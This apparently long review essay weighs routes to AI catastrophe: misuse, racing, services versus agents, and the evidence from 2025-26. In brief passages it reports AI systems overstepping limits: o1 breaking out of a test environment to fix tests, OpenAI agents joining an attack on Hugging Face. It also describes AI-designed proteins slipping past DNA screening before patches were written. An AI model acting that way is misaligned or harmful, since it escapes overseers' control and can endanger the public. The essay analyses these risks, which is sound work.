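Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI agents at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a race tend to assume that technical research can align AGI, and that the winner can then use it safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that there are several credible and independent catastrophic risks. They count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad, and they take five examples from earlier writers:

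- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- A person or group uses an aligned AGI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid advances cause one disruption after another, until weakened social systems collapse together.
- Competition leads people to hand power to AI systems bit by bit, even though each system does what its users intend.

Alignment by itself removes only the risk of takeover by a misaligned AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about alignment, not alternative designs, but most of their argument applies to those designs too. For instance, a preventive war requires only that a government believes its rival's AI will provide a decisive strategic advantage. A huge number of obedient AI services could create that belief as well as an agent could.

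Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the five risks "independent" because they rest on different assumptions, so somebody who rejects one risk has little reason to reject the rest. The risks are not statistically independent, since all five assume that AI becomes far more capable. They note that some of the risks may even be anti-correlated, because learning that misaligned takeover is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely. Each risk also arises more than once. A government might prevent misuse for twenty years and then fail when the technology or the people in charge change.

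Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss nuclear war most fully. Besides preventive war, they describe three ways AI could weaken deterrence, none of which requires the AI to have goals of its own. Large numbers of autonomous drones could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, or could disable the command systems a country needs to retaliate. Better intelligence could reveal where a country's missiles and submarines are. AI advice could leave leaders with less time to decide. They cite experiments from 2024 in which language models showed a worrying tendency to escalate, though they accept that reliable AI advice might also improve leaders' decisions.

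Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that many of the remedies are political. Progress in machine learning will not produce an agreement between the United States and China that removes the loser's incentive to start a war. Legislatures and institutions also need time to adapt, which they would not have in a race. The argument is persuasive that catastrophe could happen in several ways and that better technology would prevent only some of them. But they assign no probabilities to the five risks, so their list cannot show where most of the danger lies.

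### When the knowledge itself is the hazard

In an older paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that some of these routes could be very likely. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than wise policy.

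To illustrate such a technology, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined case, Leo Szilard, the physicist who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not warn his colleagues without spreading the secret, and other physicists would eventually discover it anyway. Governments might close physics departments or confiscate glass, but neither measure would work for long. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

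The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody strongly opposes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are involved.
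- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, which correspond fairly well to Dafoe's categories. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the danger would be misuse. Two others are structural. In a "safe first strike" world, technology gives an advantage to whichever great power attacks first, as it might if submarines became easy to find. In a world with much worse global warming, millions of people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the total is ruinous. The fourth is an accident, in which a technology has a hidden danger that nobody discovers in time. Bostrom recalls the American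 hydrogen bomb test of 1954, Castle Bravo, which had a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because its designers had misjudged one form of lithium. Scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they were right.

Simple probability shows why easy access matters so much. If *N* people have the means to cause a disaster, and each would independently choose to do so with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of them tries is

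$$1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-Nq}.$$

Suppose that only one person in a million would attempt a catastrophic attack if they were able to. The chance that at least one person tries is about 0.1% with 1,000 capable people and 63% with a million, and it is almost certain with ten million. These numbers are invented, and an attempt can fail. But AI that spreads expertise would increase the number of capable people without changing anybody's motives, whether or not the AI had goals.

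Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He sees little hope of stopping technological progress in general, so a general defence would need far more effective policing and global governance. For particular dangers he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories need not own the machines. According to a comment on the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he considers worldwide surveillance necessary only against something like a biological weapon that one attacker could use to kill billions, although critics sometimes accuse him of simply recommending it. The comment also quotes him as saying that the case for such measures is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

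#### Nielsen's case against alignment as the main goal

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen applies this reasoning to artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He argues that the basic danger is the power such systems would confer, whether people or out-of-control machines use it. Deep understanding of nature serves both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, made modern semiconductors possible and helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", cheap and easily made technologies that could end humanity or kill most people. His candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

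Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen considers such safeguards unstable. Understanding the world is a clear and fixed goal, whereas a safeguard depends on shifting agreement about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armed forces, open-source groups and idealists will set different limits. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove from a published model.

His criticism of alignment research follows from this. One of its best-known products is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed as a consumer product, and that success helped set off a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it anyway to please customers and governments. He would rather additional effort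 went into governance and defences outside the companies. He does not want misaligned systems, but he thinks controlling AI is only one part of being safe from it.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares the problem to fire. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it. Nearly all of that protection is in buildings, alarms, regulations and fire services, and no one tries to make a match that will light only safe fires. Nielsen calls this sort of protective work external alignment, and says it has historically been slower and more expensive than making a product safe, and that the market has rewarded it less.

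If Nielsen is right, non-agentic AI has a particular problem, because Scientist AI is meant to understand the world as accurately as possible, and that is the ability he fears. His argument implies that somebody would eventually build an equally good predictor without the limits Bengio's group proposes on the questions it can be asked. Even on his view, changing the paradigm would help, because he also wants to prevent loss of control, which he treats as a special case of the wider danger.

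His argument depends heavily on how many recipes for ruin nature contains. Nobody knows of one yet, and Nielsen describes a long exchange with an acquaintance in which neither could prove his intuition about it. In his 2026 essay, he asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1960 only great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, and they needed a sizeable fraction of the world's resources to maintain that threat. By 2026, he writes, bioengineering has put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost. AI could also cause a catastrophe without discovering anything. If AI systems already ran enough of the world's food, power and transport, they could deny people basic necessities using ordinary technology. Whether people could control the systems would then matter much more than new knowledge.

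### Are misaligned agents so much worse that the rest hardly matters?

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, objects that one superintelligent system, a "singleton", may come to dominate everything else. In that case almost everything would depend on whether the system was aligned. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that companies already supply it in abundance. His reply addresses what one more researcher should work on, but not Byrnes's point about how much of the danger comes from misalignment.

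Counting routes does not answer him either, since one route with a 30% chance of disaster is more dangerous than four routes with a 1% chance each. Some researchers think the odds are uneven in this way. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run for a century or more without a single bug. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, including any that AI helps to cause.

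Misaligned agents might also be more lethal, because a hostile and highly intelligent agent could respond to each defence, whereas a virus cannot plan a way around a quarantine. How much this matters depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie separate catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of humanity but allow recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. If only existential risks count, a pandemic that kills 800 million people is excluded, and misaligned agents account for a larger share of the remaining risk. If 100 million deaths are enough, as they are for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the other routes to catastrophe matter more.

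Even under the stricter standard, Grey and Segerie also count a permanent totalitarian regime, which obedient AI could help a ruler create, so misaligned agents are not the only concern. The objection is therefore quite strong against a view that rests mainly on terrorism and pandemics, but weaker against one that stresses the seizure of power.

### Are the remaining risks ordinary ones?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that catastrophe is as close as either group believes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they present their thesis as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species.

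Their reasoning draws on research into how technologies spread. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as the large language model, from developing it into products, such as an AI code editor, and from the later stages in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. He stresses the large gap between models and products. A hospital, for example, might have a model that predicts drug shortages very well but still need years to connect its stock records, retrain its pharmacists and settle who is liable for errors. Such delays give people time to notice and correct faults.

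This thesis concerns how quickly the rest of the world changes, so fast progress in AI models does not by itself refute it, nor would slow progress prove it. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay had surged after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5. They asked how reliable people's evidence could be if a single product changed their minds.

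For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, roughly the ability to limit damage and recover from it. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, and warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence will make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that this warning doesn't extend to laws against existing harms such as deepfakes. Resilience is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on how AI is built. Disease monitoring and spare vaccine capacity help against a pandemic whether the attacker used an agent, a predictor or no AI at all. Nielsen wants many of the same defences but is far less confident that they will be ready in time.

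The 2026 critique says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but it rejects their inference from gradual impacts to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. Their argument has a more specific problem with misuse. Theories of diffusion explain why hospitals, firms and governments are slow to adopt new tools, but a small group planning an attack doesn't have to wait for them. It needs only one capable model and one success. Slow diffusion could even help the attackers, since the defenders are mostly large institutions. The case for viewing AI as normal technology is strongest for harms that build up through widespread use, such as people's gradual loss of influence, and weakest if something like Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons exists. Resilience works only if society can still respond after the first attack.

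### Who holds which view

*Why They Disagree* (2026), a study of podcast interviews, gives some idea of how common these positions are. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They broke each argument into premises, which they sorted into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. They then compared the optimists' arguments with the pessimists' to find the premises on which the two sides disagreed.

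On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. Claims about causes accounted for 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts for 26% and values for only 11%. Both sides generally think extinction would be terrible, but they differ over how AI will develop and what it will lead to.

The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Another frequent argument was that technology is outpacing human oversight, which could apply to either an agent or a badly governed set of tools. Among the optimists, 10 speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and others argued, much as Drexler does, that AI lacks the drives that evolution produces. The most common fear in this sample is therefore the one that a change of paradigm addresses, and the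 view that most of the danger lies in how people use and organise AI is not typical of the pessimists. But the guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues did not ask them how they would divide the danger between misuse and misaligned agents.

One pair they compare in detail is Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun's optimism covers bioweapons and mass persuasion as well as rogue superintelligence, and his reasoning resembles the argument for resilience. He expects countermeasures to follow each new threat, as they have in the past, and personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential disaster. Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute largely to whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up,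 and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody gains a lasting decisive advantage. That would make it harder for one company or government to dominate the rest. But it would also give more people access to the most powerful systems, and wide access is what makes disaster likely in Bostrom's vulnerable world.

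## The case that services will turn into agents anyway

Drexler and Nielsen disagree about how much danger a change of paradigm would remove, but their disagreement matters only if the change lasts. Some researchers think it wouldn't. In their view, developers could begin with bounded services or pure predictors and still end up with agents, because each small step in that direction would attract customers and help them compete. Developers would gradually drop the budgets and deadlines that are supposed to keep services safe, and the danger of monolithic agents would return.

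### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo (2019) made this argument in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* after several conversations with Drexler. He agreed with much of Drexler's model. He expected AI services to replace people at most difficult mental jobs well before anyone built a single system better than humans at nearly everything. For example, a service might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

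He objects that developers would then face a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. In the hospital, a forecasting tool that uses only last year's ward figures is harmless, but staff have to enter every flu outbreak and factory fire. A tool that processes the news and predicts what suppliers and other hospitals will do needs much less help, but it also contains most of the knowledge that an agent would need to outmanoeuvre them.

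Ngo doubts that weak services can be combined well, because many tasks don't split into separate parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another service that writes essays. He accepts that a general AI might have parts, but he thinks it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify, or even understand, what each part does and how the parts connect. Systems that learned a whole task in one piece were already outperforming systems that people had designed in pieces. Without such a requirement, the word "service" would be meaningless, since each lobe of a human brain would count as one.

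Even when a task does split into parts, the parts may need the same abilities. A drug buyer and a bed manager both have to read reports, estimate demand and write to people. Building those abilities once takes less work, and a system that can pick up new jobs without retraining saves even more. Ngo argues that such a system is no longer a service but the general AI that safety researchers usually worry about. But shared abilities are only a reason to have one model, and one model can do twenty separate jobs, each with its own budget and deadline. It becomes a general agent only if something also joins the jobs together and gives them a lasting goal.

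Ngo suggests two things that would turn services into agents. One is the pressure to remove people who slow things down. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one AI proposes or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Its owners can then connect the AIs and give the combined system an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

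The other is a coordinating service. Somebody has to decide which services to use for a new job, and a system that does this for any job needs broad knowledge of the world and skill at planning. A translation service can stop after each document, but a system that coordinates a hospital's preparations for a pandemic has to follow its plan for months. If training has given it goals of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler could reply that the coordinator should itself consist of bounded services, as in his scheme where rival models propose plans and officials choose between them. Ngo expected this reply and thought the real disagreement would then be about how competitive such a division is. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much performance developers lose when they divide work in ways that people can follow, and somebody could measure that loss.

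Ngo's last argument is that even if the services model succeeds at first, people will eventually be able to build unified agents too. He expects these agents to overtake the services because they have a more efficient internal structure and optimise harder for self-improvement. He doesn't think the world should rely on global coordination to stop anyone from building them.

### Why a tool might lose to an agent

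The idea of "tool AI" goes back to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, which Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky says that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then displays that action, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky found this encouraging because programmers can leave out the step in which the system acts. But anyone else can put that step back, just as a short program can turn Bengio's predictor into an agent.

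Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, gives two reasons why people would put it back. The economic reason is that human approval takes time. Suppose a person's part of a process takes a fraction *h* of the time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster. By a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s} \le \frac{1}{h}.$$

If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, for instance, the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The pressure to remove the overseer also grows as AI improves. Suppose that a hospital's drug order takes an hour, of which the pharmacist's approval takes six minutes:

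| Speed of the AI's part | Time for the AI's part | Time for approval | Speed-up from removing the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.4 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 32 seconds | 6 minutes | 12 times |

The pharmacist works at the same speed throughout but goes from causing a small part of the delay to causing nearly all of it. How much this matters depends on how valuable speed is. A hospital that orders drugs once a day gains almost nothing by finishing in 32 seconds instead of six and a half minutes. Gwern's examples are financial trading and military drones, where delay is unusually damaging. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

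Gwern's other reason is that agents would be more intelligent. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose what to look at next. For example, a medical trial that analyses its results as they arrive can often stop after treating a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. An AI system can likewise choose which examples to train on, which experiments to run and how long to compute. Given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, the best agent must also be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so serve as a tool.

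The proof compares only performance, and doesn't subtract anything for the harm a bad action could do. It also uses "action" very broadly. Gwern counts attention mechanisms, by which a translation model gives more weight to some words of a sentence than to others. A model can do that without having any use for money or a data centre. Bengio's design would allow it too, since his rule forbids rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, but doesn't forbid choosing what to calculate. Gwern answers that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings. He sees only layers, and a system can do more if it controls more of them. The disagreement is then about how far out the useful layers go. Running experiments and searching the internet are already quite far from the calculation.

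Training and planning may also turn services into agents, even without pressure from competitors. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that must find the best plan within its controller's resources. The AI is itself one of those resources, and possibly the most powerful, so the best plan might be to let it act, and an honest tool could therefore recommend that it be turned into an agent.

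### General intelligence from limited agents

General AI might also arrive without anyone deciding to build it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe what they call a patchwork AGI, a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills. They illustrate it with a financial report that no single agent in the network could write:

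1. One agent accepts the job and asks a second to search for market news and company filings.
2. A third extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. A fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. The first agent combines the results into a report.

All of this fits within Drexler's model, which Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite as a precedent. Their economic argument is also close to his. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and then need software to send each task to the right one. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, make this easier. If the cost of connecting agents fell almost to zero, the network might grow faster than its safety measures. A better coordinating program could quite suddenly turn a loose network into a general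 intelligence. The network may not need a coordinator if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack. People could still take part by doing narrow jobs for a system that sets the objectives.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that a group of agents can have aims that none of its members has, as a corporation can. Testing each agent separately would not reveal those aims. There might also be no clear moment when general intelligence arrives. They suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

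The hypothesis is more convincing about abilities than about goals. A stock market takes in more information than any trader has, yet it isn't trying to achieve anything. A network of hospital services could similarly become able to do almost any administrative task without any part of it aiming beyond the next order. The hypothesis also fits poorly with Ngo's argument, because he expects efficiency to favour one unified system, while Tomašev and colleagues expect it to favour many cheap specialists.

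### Drexler's reply

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its abstract model of AI development fitted reality quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He admitted that language models might offer a more direct route to general agents than he had thought, and that people seemed likely to build such agents even though services had made them less valuable. He had also argued in the report that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He now thought language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively.

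He also found language models "far from reassuring" because they have learned to imitate many kinds of people. A prompt can therefore lead a model to play the part of an agent with dangerous plans, whether or not those plans would be rational for it.

But Drexler kept his main claim. He argued that general abilities make specialised roles easier to fill, because developers can adapt one model to many tasks with some extra training or a suitable prompt. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones. He moved some way towards Ngo on coordination. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and direct other models, until they did everything a well-aligned general agent would do. He thought these services would be easier to monitor and correct than a single agent,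 and that their failures would be milder because their goals would be scattered and limited.

In his report, Drexler also answers the argument from speed. People can guide and monitor a fast process without taking part in each step. The pharmacist could set a spending limit in the morning and check a sample of orders in the evening, without delaying the orders in between. Drexler thought this would work well for basic AI research but was more cautious about applications that act in the world. The pharmacist's evening check, for example, would come too late to prevent harm from an order earlier that day.

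*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, describes his writing as a map of what people could build, meant to help them choose better, and not quite a prediction or a recommendation. The guide also notes that he says little about the circumstances in which people would want agents. That is a serious gap, because showing that a safer option exists doesn't show that anyone under competitive pressure will choose it.

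### What companies built in 2025 and 2026

Leading AI companies now sell general models as services and run many copies of them together. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. The same month, Anthropic announced a search of DNA databases by about 950 agents running its Claude models.

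The way OpenAI got its agents to cooperate supports Ngo's prediction that learned connections would beat those that people specify. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, had long thought the field's methods needed too much handholding. A slide from the company's 2025 developer conference shows the older approach, with a strict structure and a formal hierarchy. OpenAI has since trained models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages, and the agents now organise themselves to suit the task. This self-organisation can also be harmful. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, forming teams and dividing up the work without prompting.

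It is less clear that the teams add abilities. Brown said he would give the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit for Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI had trained a very powerful model. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the benefit came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better than 10 or 30 within two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Toby Ord treats this as a question of how well agents can share work. If *N* agents finish a task *N*<sup>λ</sup> times faster than one, λ would be 1 for perfect sharing, and he estimates that it is 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A hundred agents would then be 10 to 25 times faster than one, but would do 4 to 10 times as much work in total.

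Controlled comparisons have given mixed results. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of three roles on 134 test tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household. After automatic improvement, the single agent's success rate had risen by 9.7 percentage points and the team's by 11.2, a difference well within chance. Even with two to three times the computing, the team only tied. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested older models on longer group tasks. The models completed survival tasks at least half the time but often failed at coordination, construction and trade. In the best case, less than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success, though this measure counts every failed task as zero. By contrast, Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat individual agents that had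 plenty of time and resources, including on one task that the single agent could not do at all.

These results count against weak services but have little bearing on strong ones. If dividing a task among copies of the same model brings little except speed, developers have no strong reason to divide it in the elaborate way Drexler recommends. But the results don't show that dividing it his way would hurt performance much, since the single agent and the team in the household experiment performed about equally well.

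#### How long one model can work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how much one model can do without help. *Measaring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the time horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

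A model that can carry out a long project by itself doesn't need people to divide it into small pieces, which removes one practical reason for using separate services. But METR's tasks, though very long, all come to an end, and somebody has decided what counts as success, so they are the sort of task that Drexler's services could perform. A longer time horizon means that a model can work for longer towards a goal somebody has given it, not that its goals extend further into the future.

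Models are also still weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI and judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks resemble Ngo's example of writing about a complicated idea, so a single model does not yet do well at the work that is hardest to divide.

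Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in messy real work. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the software that serves finished models to users. People remain central to the work, but this is weak support for a bounded paradigm, because they seem to be there mainly to do what the agents can't, and the agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled in seven months.

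### Which predictions came true

Ngo was right that shared abilities would favour general models and that learned coordination would beat hand-made designs. Gwern was right that companies would want agents, and partly right about learning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding. But developers apply it to models that have already learned by predicting a fixed body of text, which is closer to how Gwern's tools learn. Ngo had thought that training agents in simulated worlds was a more likely route.

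Drexler was wrong about specialised systems, as he says himself, but right that very general ability can be used for a limited task. The Navier–Stokes agents had one problem to solve and finished after 88 hours, and another AI model then spent 17 hours rewriting the result so that a computer could check it. Tomašev and colleagues were right about large networks of cooperating agents, but these networks consist mostly of copies of one model that is already very capable alone, so they are not much like a patchwork of specialists.

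The most worrying feature of this outcome is that the limits on a general model come from its instructions and the software around it, and its owner can change both in an afternoon. Those limits are why it stops when it has finished translating a document, whereas a translation program from 2019 could only translate. People still mostly use AI in the way the services model describes, but the systems are now able to do more than that. None of this evidence tests Ngo's last prediction, that agents with unbounded goals would overtake a well-organised system of services.

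### What would show that limits can survive competition

A direct test would compare two ways of doing a long job, such as managing a hospital's drug supply for a year, with the same model, budget and deadline. One would use a single agent with broad authority, and the other a set of services with time limits, separate checks and human approval. The experiments with teams don't test this, because they vary the number of agents and not the limits on their goals. If the single agent did 5% better and that gap stayed the same over several generations of models, it would be good evidence for Drexler. If the gap widened with each generation, as in the pharmacist's case, the limits would probably not last without legal force.

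The coordinator needs a separate test because it is the component most likely to become an agent. Developers could erase its memory after each stage and restart it from a written plan that officials had approved. If it did nearly as well as one that ran without interruption, managing a long project would not require a system with a long-term goal. If it did much worse, Ngo's argument would be much stronger.

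Market evidence would have to come from buyers who can choose between services and agents, especially in trading, cyber defence and war, where speed is worth most. Even a small advantage for agents could be decisive there, because a company doesn't pay for most of the damage in a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm worth $2 billion gains $3 million a year by removing human approval, and that this adds a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a disaster costing the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the firm can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year, and removing the approval is profitable. If firms in this position kept their limits anyway, because of insurance, liability or law, that would be better evidence than any benchmark that bounded services can last.

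## Misuse of services that do what they are asked

Even if those limits last, and every AI service keeps its budget, its deadline and its lack of goals, someone who wanted to kill a great many people could still use the services. None of them would have to malfunction, because the purpose would come from the user.

Deliberate harm requires intent, capability (the knowledge and skill to do it) and access to the materials, the equipment or the target. AI mainly supplies capability and probably has little effect on intent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but highly likely that it will increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

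A bounded service can help with a crime without receiving a suspicious request. A gang planning to rob a hospital's drug storeroom could use one service to translate the manual of a foreign safe, another to predict traffic at three in the morning, and a third to compile a list of night staff from old newsletters. Locksmiths, ambulance drivers and union officials make the same requests for legitimate reasons. Each service's job ends when it returns an answer, and only the gang has the whole plan. An agent that ran the robbery from start to finish would at least have the plan in its input, so its developer could train it to refuse.

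A model that knows how to help with an attack may still refuse. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, assumes that all leading models will eventually know enough to give terrorists meaningful help if they are not restricted. It found no plans to measure systematically how those models respond when a user asks for help with a terrorist attack.

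### Tools built for one job

Drug-design software proposes molecules and scores them, normally lowering a molecule's score if it is predicted to be toxic. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reversed that part of the scoring, so that predicted toxicity raised the score. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, reports that in under six hours the software generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

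Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. The people who ran the experiment were specialists, and they did not have to obtain ingredients or deliver anything. Even a very toxic chemical has to reach each victim, so a better poison is far from enough to kill 100 million people. The experiment did show that the search works equally well whether it is set to avoid toxicity or to seek it. A refusal seems unlikely to help, since such a program receives a scoring rule rather than a request, and honest chemists need accurate predictions of toxicity too.

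Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with sequences known to be dangerous. A second study, led by Microsoft and published in *Science* (Wittmann et al., 2025), tested whether AI could disguise harmful proteins well enough to get past these checks. The researchers used freely available design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, with altered sequences but structures that might still work. Four screening programs did not catch the variants reliably. The researchers then helped the programs' makers write patches, and the detection rate for the variants most likely to work rose to about 97%.

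This study was also done on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. Unlike a virus, a protein cannot spread from person to person. The study is still the best example so far of defenders finding and fixing this kind of vulnerability before anyone was known to have exploited it. The remaining 3% matters less than it might seem, because an attacker would not know which variants those were, and every failed order would alert a company.

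Neither tool pursued goals in the world or could hold a conversation. Both were already the sort of bounded service that Drexler recommends, so a change of paradigm would not alter them.

### Can a novice use what a general model knows?

Specialist tools are most useful to specialists, but general language models worry biosecurity researchers because they can explain things to people who don't know what to ask. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). The leading model on that test scored 43.8% and the virologists 22.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. But a high score doesn't show that an untrained person could use the answers in a laboratory.

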